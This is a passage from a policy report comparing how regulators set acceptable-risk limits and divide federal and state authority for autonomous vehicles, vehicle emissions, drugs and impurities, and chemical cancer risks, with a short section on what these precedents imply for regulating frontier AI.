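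The federal government has begun to move into this gap. In June 2026 the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. A month later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) described work on new federal requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. A federal standard for driving behavior would trigger the existing preemption clause and could displace state rules on the same behavior without a new act of Congress.

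States are writing rules in the meantime. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reported public wariness and litigation as driverless trucks moved from testing to deployment.

Bills in Congress would go further than the Safety Act. The House passed the first major one, the SELF DRIVE Act, in 2017. It would have barred any state rule on the "design, construction, or performance" of automated vehicles unless the rule was identical to a federal standard. Because it omitted the Safety Act's phrase "when a standard is in effect," states would have lost their authority on the day the law took effect, perhaps years before NHTSA wrote anything to replace their rules. The bill left states licensing, registration, insurance and traffic law, unless they used these powers to restrict vehicle performance unreasonably, and it included a savings clause for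 lawsuits. A companion bill died in the Senate in 2018 amid objections from trial lawyers to contracts that could force injured passengers into private arbitration.

A successor, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would again preempt state rules on the design and performance of automated driving systems. In exchange, developers would have to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough to use. The bill would also let a manufacturer sell up to 90,000 vehicles a year exempt from standards written for human drivers, compared with 2,500 today. Industry groups want uniformity more broadly. The American Trucking Associations, for example, supports the proposed Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act (Guthrie 2026, *ATA backs bill to preserve universal vehicle safety regulations*).

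These bills make the most sense for trucks that cross several states in a day, because one state's refusal can close a whole route. The objection is that a safety case's value depends on who reviews it. A bill that only requires the developer to keep the document on file would replace California's permit with something closer to self-certification, even though standard crash tests would not reveal the vehicle's dangerous behavior.

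### California's separate emission limits

Congress divided authority differently for exhaust pollution. Section 209 of the Clean Air Act prohibits states from setting emission standards for new vehicles, but requires EPA to waive the prohibition for any state that had standards before March 30, 1966, which only California did. EPA can refuse a waiver only if it finds that California was arbitrary in concluding that its standards are, taken together, at least as protective as the federal ones, that California does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions," or that manufacturers lack the time or technology to comply. Opponents of California's stricter standards therefore bear the burden of showing that one of these grounds applies.

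Since 1977, section 177 has let other states adopt California's standards instead of the federal ones if they copy them exactly. States cannot write their own, so carmakers have to design for at most two sets of rules. A state without California's technical staff can still choose a stricter limit than the federal one. More than a dozen states have adopted at least some of California's standards.

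The waiver lasts only as long as the federal government allows it. The first Trump administration withdrew part of one in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In 2025 opponents turned to the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel a recent federal rule by simple majority, without the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. This makes a withdrawal much harder to reverse, because the agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new law.

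According to the California Attorney General, EPA had always treated its waivers as "orders", which the act does not cover. In February 2025 it relabeled three of them as "rules" and sent them to Congress. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, and the Senate's parliamentarian both concluded that the act did not apply. The Senate still voted to cancel the waivers that May, as Streetsblog's *See You in Court* (2025) reported, and President Trump signed the resolutions on June 12. The most important of the three had allowed California to phase out sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035. The other two covered heavy trucks.

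California and ten other states sued on the same day. The other states had adopted at least one of the canceled standards under section 177 (Climate Litigation Database, *California v. United States*), so they lost their stricter limits too. At a February 2026 hearing, Judge Haywood Gilliam said some of the states' claims faced "a significant challenge" (Atkins, 2026, *Calif. EV Waiver Fight Faces 'Significant' Hurdles, Judge Says*). He also saw "some irregularity" in how Congress had acted (California Insider, *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress*). In July an appeals court ruled on which trade groups could join the case, but not on whether the resolutions were lawful. The case was still pending in early November 2026.

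In June 2026, EPA used the same method on four more waivers granted between 2009 and 2024, including the one for California's first greenhouse gas standards for cars. The federal government had already abandoned its own greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, so repealing the waivers would leave carmakers with none at either level (Guillén, 2026, *EPA sends more California waivers to the GOP buzzsaw*). Federal law would then preempt state standards even though no federal standard existed.

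California sued in Washington, and this time it won an early ruling. On September 2, Judge Beryl Howell ordered EPA to restore the earlier status of the four waivers as far as it could. She wrote that the agency was asking the court to "engage in Orwellian doublethink", according to Shepardson (2026), in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*. The Climate Litigation Database's *California v. EPA* (2026) reports her finding that EPA had not explained why it changed a long-standing policy and had denied changing it. Later in September she extended the order to two more waivers.

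The administration appealed, and Howell paused the case on October 20 until the appeals court rules. On November 4, senior Republican senators asked that court to overturn her order. By then, the Senate had effectively run out of time to use the simple-majority procedure on these waivers (Shepardson, 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*). California therefore still has them for now, while the three that Congress canceled in 2025 remain canceled.

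### Europe's one in ten million per hour

European governments check a vehicle before it goes on sale. Under type approval, a manufacturer submits a new model to the authority of any member state, which examines it and has it tested. An approval from one authority is valid across the EU. All member states apply the same technical requirements. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) sets the main safety rules and leaves the details of automated driving to the European Commission.

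The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles in a predefined area, on a fixed route between hubs, or in a parking facility. It defines "unreasonable risk" as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. This threshold would tighten if human driving became safer.

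In a footnote, the Commission uses EU accident data for several types of road vehicle to suggest that authorities could judge new systems by "indicative aggregated acceptance criteria" of 10^-7 fatalities per hour of operation. This is not a binding limit, and a manufacturer may use other metrics and methods if it can show that the system poses no unreasonable risk compared with human driving.

The figure resembles the 10^-7 per flight hour that British regulators once allowed for all of an airliner's systems, but it counts deaths instead of accidents. It is also demanding by American standards. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year. Assuming an average speed of 30 miles per hour:

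3.3 trillion miles ÷ 30 miles per hour = 110 billion hours

110 billion hours × 10^-7 = 11,000 deaths per year

That is less than a third of the actual toll, though the comparison is rough because the American total includes motorcycles and all types of road.

Nobody can confirm the European figure of fewer than 10^-7 deaths per hour by counting deaths before approval. To be 95% confident that a system meets it, an authority would need to see about 30 million hours of driving without a death. The regulation originally limited production to 1,500 vehicles per type per year, according to a UK Government memorandum. If 1,500 robotaxis each drove 5,000 hours a year, they would need four years to gather that much evidence, provided the software did not change.

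The authority therefore relies mostly on the manufacturer's documents. It audits the company's safety management, examines its choice of traffic scenarios and simulations, and verifies the argument through "targeted spot checks and tests". If the authority is satisfied, the residual risk counts as acceptable under the regulation for the vehicle's entry into service. The manufacturer remains responsible for safety over the system's lifetime and must report on how the vehicles perform in use. The amended text that the European Commission (2026) adopted in March requires manufacturers to arrange for their suppliers and service providers to meet safety-management requirements too.

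The EU's 2022 regulation preserves member states' right to regulate how automated vehicles circulate and how safely they operate in traffic. Germany divides the task again between a federal authority, which approves the vehicle, and state authorities, which approve the area where it may drive. The EU has thus kept the old split between vehicle rules and traffic rules, but a public authority reviews the vehicle's ability to drive before it can carry paying passengers.

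### Two treaties for one global rule

Many of the EU's vehicle requirements come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a United Nations body in Geneva. It administers two main treaties because its members disagree about who should check that a car complies.

Under the 1958 agreement, countries adopt common UN regulations and recognize one another's type approvals. Each country may decline to apply a particular regulation. A Japanese approval for brakes is valid in Europe if both sides apply the regulation on brakes. The EU, Britain and Japan belong to the agreement, but the United States does not, because its manufacturers certify their own vehicles and it has no approvals to exchange.

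The 1998 agreement was designed to include such countries, and the United States and China are both members. Its parties adopt global technical regulations by consensus, without recognizing one another's approvals. A country that votes for a regulation must start its own process for adopting it, but can still reject it when that process ends. NHTSA, for instance, would have to put a global regulation through an American rulemaking, including the usual cost-benefit analysis.

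WP.29 has prepared parallel regulations on automated driving under both treaties. A working party approved the drafts in January 2026 and sent them to WP.29 for a vote in June. The drafts require a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use, and the system is expected to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. Under the 1958 agreement, countries can object to a new regulation for six months after the UN notifies them of it, so the 1958 version would not have been in force by early December even if it was approved in June.

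## Drugs and the weighing of benefit against risk

Drug regulators set no general limit on how many deaths a medicine may cause. In the United States, federal law bars a company from selling a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it as safe and effective for the uses on its label. All drugs can have harmful effects, so under the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), a company shows that a drug is safe by showing that its benefits outweigh its risks.

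The agency makes this judgment separately for each use of each drug. Reviewers consider how serious the disease is, what other treatments exist, how much the drug helps, how often it causes serious harm and how uncertain all of this is. They record their reasoning in a standard form but don't use a formula to turn the entries into a score. The FDA accepts more risk when patients have a serious disease and no good treatment, and less for preventive medicines, because the people who take them may be healthy.

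The accepted risk therefore varies widely. In 2005 the makers of natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, suspended sales because a rare brain infection had struck three of about 3,000 trial patients and killed two. The FDA let the drug return a year later under tight restrictions, although the estimated risk of infection was one in 1,000. RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes diarrhea in infants, left the US market in 1999 because it caused a bowel obstruction in roughly one in 10,000 infants who received it. Most of the affected infants recovered with treatment.

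The same test can also give different results in different countries. Rotavirus killed a few dozen American children a year but hundreds of thousands of children in poorer countries, where RotaShield would almost certainly have prevented far more deaths than it caused. Those countries did not adopt it after the United States dropped it.

For an especially risky drug, the FDA can require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), which may restrict who can prescribe or dispense it. States license doctors and pharmacists, so the federal and state governments both influence how much harm an approved drug does.

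### The one-in-100,000 limit for impurities

Drug regulators do set numerical limits on some risks that bring the patient no benefit. Manufacturing leaves traces of other chemicals in medicines, and some of these are mutagenic, meaning they damage DNA and may cause cancer. The limit for these comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and industry associations write common technical standards. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M7(R2) Guideline on assessment and control of DNA reactive (mutagenic) impurities* (2023) allows 1.5 micrograms a day of a mutagenic impurity in a drug that patients take for life, an intake it associates with a theoretical lifetime cancer risk of one in 100,000.

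The calculation starts with the daily dose that gives tumors to half of a group of laboratory animals. Toxicologists assume that risk falls in proportion to dose, so they divide that dose by 50,000 to get from a risk of one in two to one in 100,000. The default limit corresponds to a tumor dose of 1.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day:

1.25 mg/kg ÷ 50,000 = 0.025 micrograms/kg

0.025 micrograms/kg × 60 kg = 1.5 micrograms per day

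The result depends on conventions such as the patient's assumed weight. The guideline uses 50 kilograms in its worked example for ethylene oxide, a known carcinogen. Using the same weight for the default limit would have made it 1.25 micrograms.

The guideline allows patients who take a drug for a shorter time to receive more of the impurity each day. The table also shows the total intake and the theoretical risk for someone who takes the maximum for the whole period, calculated from the guideline's lifetime total of 38.3 milligrams.

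| Length of treatment | Daily limit for one impurity | Maximum total intake | Theoretical lifetime cancer risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 month | 120 micrograms | 3.6 mg | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 1 to 12 months | 20 micrograms | 7.3 mg | 1 in 525,000 |
| 1 to 10 years | 10 micrograms | 36.5 mg | 1 in 105,000 |
| More than 10 years | 1.5 micrograms | 38.3 mg | 1 in 100,000 |

These limits apply to each impurity. If a long-term drug has three or more, the guideline generally caps their total at 5 micrograms a day, which by the same arithmetic is a risk of one in 30,000. The guideline calls its risk figure "highly hypothetical" and describes the true increase in cancer as much smaller, because the method relies on the most sensitive animals and tumor sites.

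Benefit still affects the acceptable risk in some cases. In early clinical trials, before anyone has shown that a drug works, the acceptable risk is one in a million. The guideline exempts drugs for advanced cancer and allows exceptions for other severe diseases. In 2021 the FDA temporarily accepted five times its usual limit for an impurity in varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, because it judged continued smoking more dangerous than the impurity.

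ICH consulted on a draft of M7 in 2013 and agreed on the text in June 2014. According to ICH's *Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2014), the final draft then went to the regulators of the EU, Japan and the United States, who each had to adopt it. The FDA issued its version as non-binding recommendations, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *US FDA issues guidance on DNA-mutating pharma impurities* (2015). Industry members of ICH help write the drafts, but only the regulators adopted the final text of later revisions.

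As in aviation, a technical number spread through guidance without a vote in any legislature. Agreement was probably easier because chemists everywhere can measure an impurity the same way, and because companies that sell the same pill worldwide want a single specification. ICH has not set a comparable limit on how many deaths a useful drug may cause.

### How the EU decides for all its members

The EU handles most innovative medicines through a centralised procedure. A company sends one application to the European Medicines Agency, whose committee for human medicines includes a member from every EU country. The committee has up to 210 days, excluding pauses while the company answers questions, to judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The European Commission then makes the decision after consulting representatives of the member states. The committee's opinion is only advisory, but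 the Commission nearly always follows it. An authorisation is valid throughout the EU.

Member states keep some control after the EU authorizes a medicine. They decide which medicines their health services buy, and in an emergency they can suspend a medicine's use on their territory while the EU reviews it. EU law also lets them prohibit or restrict the use of medicines for contraception or abortion. European countries disagree about the morality of both, and this exception lets them share one scientific assessment without settling that disagreement.

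AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, which caused rare and sometimes fatal blood clots, tested this arrangement in 2021. The European Medicines Agency estimated about one case per 100,000 vaccinated people and concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks. Denmark estimated one case per 40,000 and dropped the vaccine from its national program that April. The country had few infections and expected enough doses of other vaccines, so Danes had less to gain from this one than people in countries with severe outbreaks. Both decisions could be right, because the EU was judging whether the vaccine should be available anywhere in the Union, while Denmark was judging whether to offer it to Danes.

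### Lawsuits over approved devices and drugs

In the United States, FDA approval allows a company to sell a product, but the type of product determines whether an injured patient can sue under state law. In 1996 a Medtronic balloon catheter burst while a doctor was using it to widen Charles Riegel's blocked artery. The doctor had inflated it beyond the pressure on the label. Riegel and his wife sued, claiming that the catheter's design and labeling were defective.

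In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one for the maker of a catheter that had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Congress had barred state requirements for medical devices that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, and the Court held that a duty enforced by a jury counts as a requirement. Justice Scalia argued that a jury sees the person a device has injured, while the patients who benefited "are not represented in court". Justice Ginsburg dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the law to protect patients and had given no sign that it meant to take away their right to compensation.

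The ruling does not protect a company that breaks federal rules. It also does not apply to most devices, which reach the market through a lighter review that mainly compares them with existing products.

Congress never passed a similar clause for prescription drugs. Its 1962 drug amendments left state law in force unless there was a "direct and positive conflict" between the two. Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected the nausea drug Phenergan by a risky method. The FDA-approved label warned of gangrene but did not forbid the method, and a jury awarded her $7.4 million.

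The Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) by six votes to three. FDA rules let a brand-name manufacturer strengthen a warning immediately and seek approval afterward, so Wyeth could have obeyed both federal and state law. The majority added that the FDA has limited resources to monitor thousands of drugs and manufacturers know more about their products than the agency does. Justice Alito objected that a jury is poorly placed to reweigh benefits and risks the agency has already weighed, much as Scalia had argued about devices.

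Generic manufacturers cannot strengthen their warnings in this way, because their labels must match the brand-name label. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the plaintiffs were two women who had developed a severe movement disorder after taking generic metoclopramide, a stomach drug. The Court held 5–4 that federal law preempted their claims, because the manufacturers could not lawfully have added the warning that state law allegedly required. The majority acknowledged that the women could have sued if their pharmacists had given them the brand-name version.

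Karen Bartlett challenged the drug itself after sulindac, a generic painkiller, caused a reaction that destroyed more than half of her skin and left her nearly blind. A jury awarded her $21 million, but another five-to-four majority threw out the award in *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013). The company could not change the drug's composition or its label, and the Court rejected the argument that it could have obeyed both federal and state law by no longer selling the drug. The majority reasoned that a company could almost always avoid a conflict by leaving the market, so accepting this argument would mean that impossibility hardly ever preempted state law.

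*Merck v. Albrecht* (2019) concerned the exception that *Wyeth* had left open for brand-name drugs, under which a company can escape liability if there is "clear evidence" that the FDA would have refused the warning. Patients claimed that Merck had failed to warn that Fosamax, its osteoporosis drug, could cause unusual thigh fractures. Merck had proposed a warning about "stress fractures", and the FDA had rejected it. The Supreme Court decided that a judge, not a jury, must determine whether the FDA ruled out the warning. The company has to show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA told the company it would not approve it.

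The device and drug cases differ because Congress wrote different statutes. The drug cases differ from one another mainly because of who could change the label. Preemption did not depend on how dangerous the drug was or how badly it hurt the patient. Generics fill about nine in ten American prescriptions, so a rule about labeling procedure decides whether most patients can sue over a missing warning. In 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic manufacturers update their own warnings, but withdrew the proposal in 2018.

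### States that restrict an approved drug

A state can also try to keep an approved drug from its residents. In 2013 the FDA approved Zohydro, a long-acting opioid painkiller, although its outside advisers had voted 11 to 2 against it. Massachusetts feared that people would crush and abuse the pills, and Governor Deval Patrick banned the drug in March 2014. In *Zogenix v. Patrick*, a federal judge blocked the ban within weeks. She reasoned that letting a state overrule the FDA's finding of safety and effectiveness would undermine the agency's ability to make drugs available. Massachusetts then imposed narrower limits on prescribing, which it had to soften before the judge let them stand.

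Eleven years later, in *GenBioPro, Inc. v. Raynes* (2025), the Fourth Circuit let a state go further. West Virginia had banned most abortions, including those with mifepristone, an FDA-approved drug subject to a REMS. A manufacturer of the generic version argued that federal law preempted the ban as it applied to the drug. The court rejected that argument by two votes to one.

Judge Wilkinson, writing for the majority, held that the state was regulating whether an abortion may take place, while the FDA regulates how doctors and pharmacies supply the drug for one. In his view, Congress's instruction to the FDA not to unduly burden patients' access restrained only the agency and did not guarantee anyone access to the drug. He also warned that the manufacturer's argument would stop states from limiting prescriptions of fentanyl, which also has a REMS. Judge Benjamin argued in dissent that Congress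 had asked the FDA to balance safety against access, and that a state upsets that balance by removing access. She added that the preempted field would be small, since only 77 REMS were active among more than 10,000 approved drugs in circulation.

The Fourth Circuit described the federal drug rules as "a regulatory floor, not a ceiling". The description fits a pollution limit better than a benefit-risk test, because lowering a pollution limit gives a state's residents more protection, while banning a medicine removes its benefits along with its risks. West Virginia also said it aimed to protect "unborn lives", which the FDA does not weigh when it judges a drug's safety for the patient.

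Boranian, a lawyer who writes about drug litigation, contrasted the decision with the earlier orders protecting a painkiller. The rulings may be consistent because the states had different reasons. Massachusetts disputed the FDA's judgment about safety, whereas West Virginia objected to abortion by any method. The Supreme Court drew a similar line in 1983 when it let California block nuclear plants for economic reasons. But a state can choose how it describes its motives. In Bloomberg Government's *Abortion Drug Ruling Unlikely to End Debate on State Oversight* (2025), the law professor Greer Donley said that the decision "theoretically provides support" for bans on other approved drugs.

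North Carolina allows medication abortion but restricts it. In a 2024 case, the Middle District of North Carolina noted that some of the state's restrictions repeated ones the FDA had imposed and later removed, and it found part of the state's law preempted. The appeal went to the Fourth Circuit, which might hear it in October 2026, according to Carolina Journal's *4th Circuit could hear NC abortion drug case in October*. If the ruling survives, a state in that circuit could ban nearly all use of the drug for abortion, but a state that allowed the drug could not bring back safety rules the FDA had dropped.

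Louisiana has challenged the federal rule in court. In 2023 the FDA stopped requiring an in-person visit for mifepristone, so doctors elsewhere can prescribe it and have it mailed into states that ban abortion. On May 1, 2026, the Fifth Circuit suspended that change while the case continued. According to Religion Clause (2026), the court held that Louisiana could sue because the change interfered with enforcement of state law, and it cited Medicaid costs that the state linked to out-of-state prescriptions. The Supreme Court blocked the suspension later that month, according to KFF's *Supreme Court Leaves Mifepristone Access Unchanged*. At a hearing in September, Fifth Circuit judges questioned whether Louisiana had the right to sue (Law360's *5th Circ. Appears Skeptical Of La. Abortion Pill Suit*). A state that wins the power to ban a product may still struggle to keep it out when other states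 and the federal government allow it.

### How far the comparison with frontier AI holds

Some US bills on frontier AI use benefit-risk language, but weighing benefit against risk works for drugs partly because the person who bears the risk usually also receives the benefit. A patient with multiple sclerosis can discuss natalizumab's risks with a doctor and refuse the drug. But people who have never used a frontier model could die in an attack that the model helped someone carry out, and nobody would have asked for their consent.

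Suppose a model saves 1,000 lives a year through better medical advice, and has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 100,000 people. The attack risk amounts to an expected 100 deaths a year, so the model passes a benefit-risk test by ten to one. It would still fail HSE's one-in-5,000 limit for major industrial accidents. A regulator that used only the benefit-risk test would let large benefits to users justify almost any danger to other people.

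Drug regulators sometimes consider people other than the patient. The FDA takes into account how vaccines affect the spread of disease, and for opioids it weighs misuse and overdose among people who were never the intended patients. Massachusetts tried to ban Zohydro partly to protect those people. Opioid deaths happen often enough for officials to count them and revise an earlier decision, but a regulator could not wait for similar data on AI catastrophes.

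Clinical trials give regulators evidence about a drug before it reaches the public. Companies test it first on dozens of people, then on hundreds or thousands. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, its true rate is probably below one in 1,000. Tests of a frontier model can measure its capabilities, but not how often someone will use it to cause a catastrophe.

In one respect, the impurity limit may be a better precedent than drug approval, because regulators set a maximum for a risk that gives patients no benefit and did so without waiting to count cancer cases. They could calculate that maximum because they had animal tumor data and a rule for extrapolating to small doses, but frontier AI has no accepted equivalent of either.

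## Chemicals and competing cancer-risk limits

Chemical regulators also extrapolate from tumor data, and they have written more explicit risk limits than regulators of aircraft, cars or medicines. But the cancer risk the law allows an American to face from a chemical depends partly on whether she breathes it at work or at home near a factory. Congress, the courts, two federal agencies and the states have all helped set these limits. Much of the law comes from disputes over benzene, a component of gasoline that causes leukemia.

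### One in 1,000 at work

Massachusetts had limited benzene in workplace air to 35 parts per million (ppm) by 1948, before any federal rule. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, adopted a limit of 10 ppm in 1971 and cut it to 1 ppm in 1978. OSHA's policy was to assume that no level of a carcinogen is safe and to set the lowest limit industry could feasibly meet, so it made no finding that 10 ppm was dangerous.

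The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980. Justice Stevens, writing for four justices, held that "safe" does not mean "risk-free" and that OSHA must first find a significant risk. For example, he wrote, a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-1,000 chance of death from regularly inhaling gasoline vapors significant.

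Stevens left OSHA to judge risks between these two figures and said the requirement was not "a mathematical straitjacket". Only two other justices joined the passage containing the numbers. OSHA has nonetheless used one in 1,000 over a 45-year working life as its benchmark for significant risk ever since.

An industry witness had testified that existing exposures would kill at most two of about 30,000 workers every six years. Over a working life, that comes to:

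2 ÷ (30,000 workers × 6 years) = 1 in 90,000 per year

45 years ÷ 90,000 = 1 in 2,000 per working life

This estimate put the risk at half of Stevens's one in 1,000. In 1987, OSHA estimated that 45 years of exposure at 10 ppm would kill 95 of every 1,000 workers. The estimates differ partly because the witness used actual exposures, while OSHA assumed exposure at the full legal limit. OSHA restored the 1 ppm limit, which by its own estimate would still allow ten deaths per 1,000 workers. OSHA thus uses the one in 1,000 threshold to decide whether it may regulate a risk, and feasibility to decide how strict the limit should be.

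Legal Planet's *Climate Change Versus the Benzene Case* (2009) argues that nothing in the statute supported the Court's demand for numbers, and that such demands make agencies choose between inaction and false certainty. The seven-year delay over benzene supports the point about inaction. Justice Rehnquist, who supplied the fifth vote, objected instead that Congress had unconstitutionally left the choice of an acceptable risk to the agency.

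States can still go further than OSHA. About twenty run their own workplace safety programs for private employers, and these programs must be at least as effective as the federal one.

### Two numbers for factory air

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act required EPA to limit hazardous air pollutants with "an ample margin of safety". In 1976 EPA set its standard for vinyl chloride, a carcinogen used to make plastics, at the level that the best available control technology could achieve. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that EPA could consider only health, and that the limit had to be zero because nobody could identify a safe level.

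The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to national regulations, rejected both positions in *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1987). EPA's lawyer had told the judges that, for a pollutant known to cause harm at 100 ppm, the agency could set the limit at 99 ppm if anything lower cost far too much. Judge Bork replied that EPA must first decide what level of risk is acceptable, without considering cost or technology. It may then set a stricter limit to provide the ample margin of safety, and it may consider cost only at that stage. The court let EPA choose the acceptable level of risk.

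In its *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989), usually called the benzene rule, EPA chose two cancer-risk levels. It first generally presumes that a lifetime risk of up to about one in 10,000 is acceptable for the person who breathes the highest modeled concentration near a plant for 70 years. It then tries to bring as many people as possible below one in a million, taking cost and feasibility into account. This structure resembles HSE's framework for tolerable risk.

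EPA had considered simpler rules, including a cap of one cancer case a year for each type of source, but decided that no single measure was enough. A risk of one in 10,000 may be tolerable if it affects three households but not if it affects a city, and an estimate for a proven human carcinogen deserves more weight than one based on limited animal data. To judge what was acceptable, the agency also surveyed other risks Americans face, which ranged from one in ten to one in ten million over a lifetime.

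The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the one-in-10,000 figure was meant to protect the roughly 300,000 most exposed people. EPA estimated that more than 99% of people within 50 kilometers of the plants would have a risk no higher than about one in a million.

For one type of plant, EPA left the job to the states. State rules had already cut benzene emissions from the production of ethylbenzene and styrene by at least 98%, leaving an estimated one cancer case nationwide every 300 years. Further controls would have cost about $200,000 a year:

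$200,000 per year × 300 years = $60 million per case prevented

That would have been the cost per case only if the controls had prevented every case. EPA expected them to reduce emissions by less than 1% more, so the true cost per case prevented would have been far higher.

Congress rewrote section 112 in 1990 because EPA had regulated only seven hazardous pollutants in two decades. The agency must now require good control technology first, then review the residual risk within eight years. EPA's *Residual Risk Report to Congress 1999* (1999) describes its methods for these reviews. Under section 112(f), if the most exposed person still faces a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or more, EPA must decide whether an ample margin of safety requires a stricter standard. The statute cites the 1989 benzene rule and preserves its approach. BNA Daily Environment Report's *Residual Risk Standards*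 (2005) described EPA's plans to use the rule's two steps.

NRDC thought Congress had made one in a million a limit, and it sued after EPA reviewed 238 plants that make or use synthetic organic chemicals and left their standards unchanged. According to NRDC (2008), the agency had found risks as high as 100 in a million (one in 10,000). The D.C. Circuit (2008) sided with EPA. FindLaw's *Nat'l Res. Def. Council v. EPA* (2008) summarizes the holding: the statute requires an ample margin of safety but does not oblige EPA to reduce every source's risk to one in a million. The figure therefore triggers a review but does not determine its result. Congress did make it a firm test elsewhere in section 112. Under the U.S. Code, EPA may remove a category of cancer-causing sources from regulation only if no source in it exposes anyone to a risk above one in a million.

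Section 112 also lets the president grant exemptions from these limits for renewable periods of up to two years if the necessary technology is unavailable and national security justifies the exemption. President Trump used this power in July 2025 to exempt chemical plants from standards that EPA had tightened the year before.

Radiation limits are much looser. Sadowitz and Graham, who surveyed the cancer risks that regulators permit, report that the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an expert body, recommends at most 100 millirem a year from environmental sources. The commission has estimated the chance of fatal cancer at about 5% per 100,000 millirem:

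100 millirem × 70 years = 7,000 millirem

7,000 ÷ 100,000 × 5% = 0.35%, or about 1 in 300

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the same annual dose as its general limit for members of the public.

### California's one in 100,000

California voters adopted Proposition 65 in 1986. It requires businesses with at least ten employees to warn people before exposing them to a listed carcinogen, unless the exposure poses "no significant risk". State regulations define this as at most one extra cancer case per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime, the same risk level that regulators use for long-term exposure to drug impurities. A company can sell a product that exceeds the threshold if it gives the warning, but many change their products to avoid it.

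Under the Supreme Court's benzene decision, OSHA had to show that a risk was significant. California's law reverses this burden by requiring a business to show that its risk is not significant. Private citizens can sue to enforce the law and keep a quarter of any civil penalty, which can reach $2,500 a day for each violation. This gives the law many enforcers, but it also encourages businesses to post warnings about trivial risks.

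California relies partly on the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, to identify carcinogens. In 2015 the agency classified the weedkiller glyphosate as a probable carcinogen, and California listed it two years later. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that compulsory warnings about glyphosate violated companies' freedom of speech, because most regulators disagreed with the classification. So a state may set and enforce its own risk limit and still lose in court on federal constitutional grounds.

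| Limit | Unit | Who set it | May states go further? |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 in 300 (radiation, general public) | Fatal cancer over 70 years, calculated from the dose limit | US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, using an international recommendation | Mostly not |
| 1 in 1,000 (significant workplace risk) | Death over a 45-year working life | OSHA, using a Supreme Court illustration | Yes, through approved state programs |
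| About 1 in 10,000 (presumed maximum, factory air) | Cancer over 70 years, most exposed person | EPA | Yes |
| 1 in 100,000 (warning threshold) | Cancer over 70 years | California | This is a state rule |
| 1 in a million (goal and trigger for review, factory air) | Cancer over 70 years | EPA for the goal, Congress for the trigger | Yes |

OSHA's benchmark is an annual risk of one in 45,000 and EPA's presumed maximum is one in 700,000, so the workplace figure is about 16 times as high. One could defend the difference by arguing that workers are paid for the risk, but that argument is weaker if they do not know about the risk or cannot easily find another job.

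### Federal floors for air and drinking water

The Clean Air Act sets minimum federal standards for factory emissions. If the president exempts a plant from one, the state can still enforce its own.

The Safe Drinking Water Act also sets a floor, but EPA chooses the limit differently, first setting an unenforceable health goal and then an enforceable limit as close to that goal as is feasible. The D.C. Circuit upheld goals of zero for five known or probable carcinogens in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987). The enforceable limits are higher because utilities cannot remove the chemicals completely at a reasonable cost.

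These limits can leave a considerable risk. In 2001 EPA lowered the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The National Research Council estimated that about one in 300 people who drank water at the new limit all their lives would develop bladder or lung cancer from the arsenic. New Jersey later set its own limit at five parts per billion. A federal floor lets a state with the money and political will protect its residents further, but people elsewhere still face the risk the federal limit allows.

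### Uniform pesticide labels and state bans

The federal pesticide law divides authority by subject. EPA registers each pesticide and approves its label, and states may not require labeling "in addition to or different from" what federal law requires. But states may restrict or ban the sale and use of EPA-approved pesticides. EPA decides whether a pesticide's risk is unreasonable by considering its economic, social and environmental costs and benefits. The law sets no numerical limit on that risk.

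States have used their power over pesticide sale and use. In 2018, Hawaii passed a ban on chlorpyrifos, an insecticide linked to harm to children's brains, and California ended nearly all use of it by the end of 2020. EPA stopped allowing residues on food in 2021, but a federal appeals court overturned that decision in 2023. The state bans stayed in force because they did not depend on EPA's decision.

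Federal law also allows towns to regulate pesticides. In 1991 the Supreme Court let a small Wisconsin town require permits for spraying. Most states have since prohibited their local governments from making such rules, so state law is now usually the main obstacle for a town that wants strict rules.

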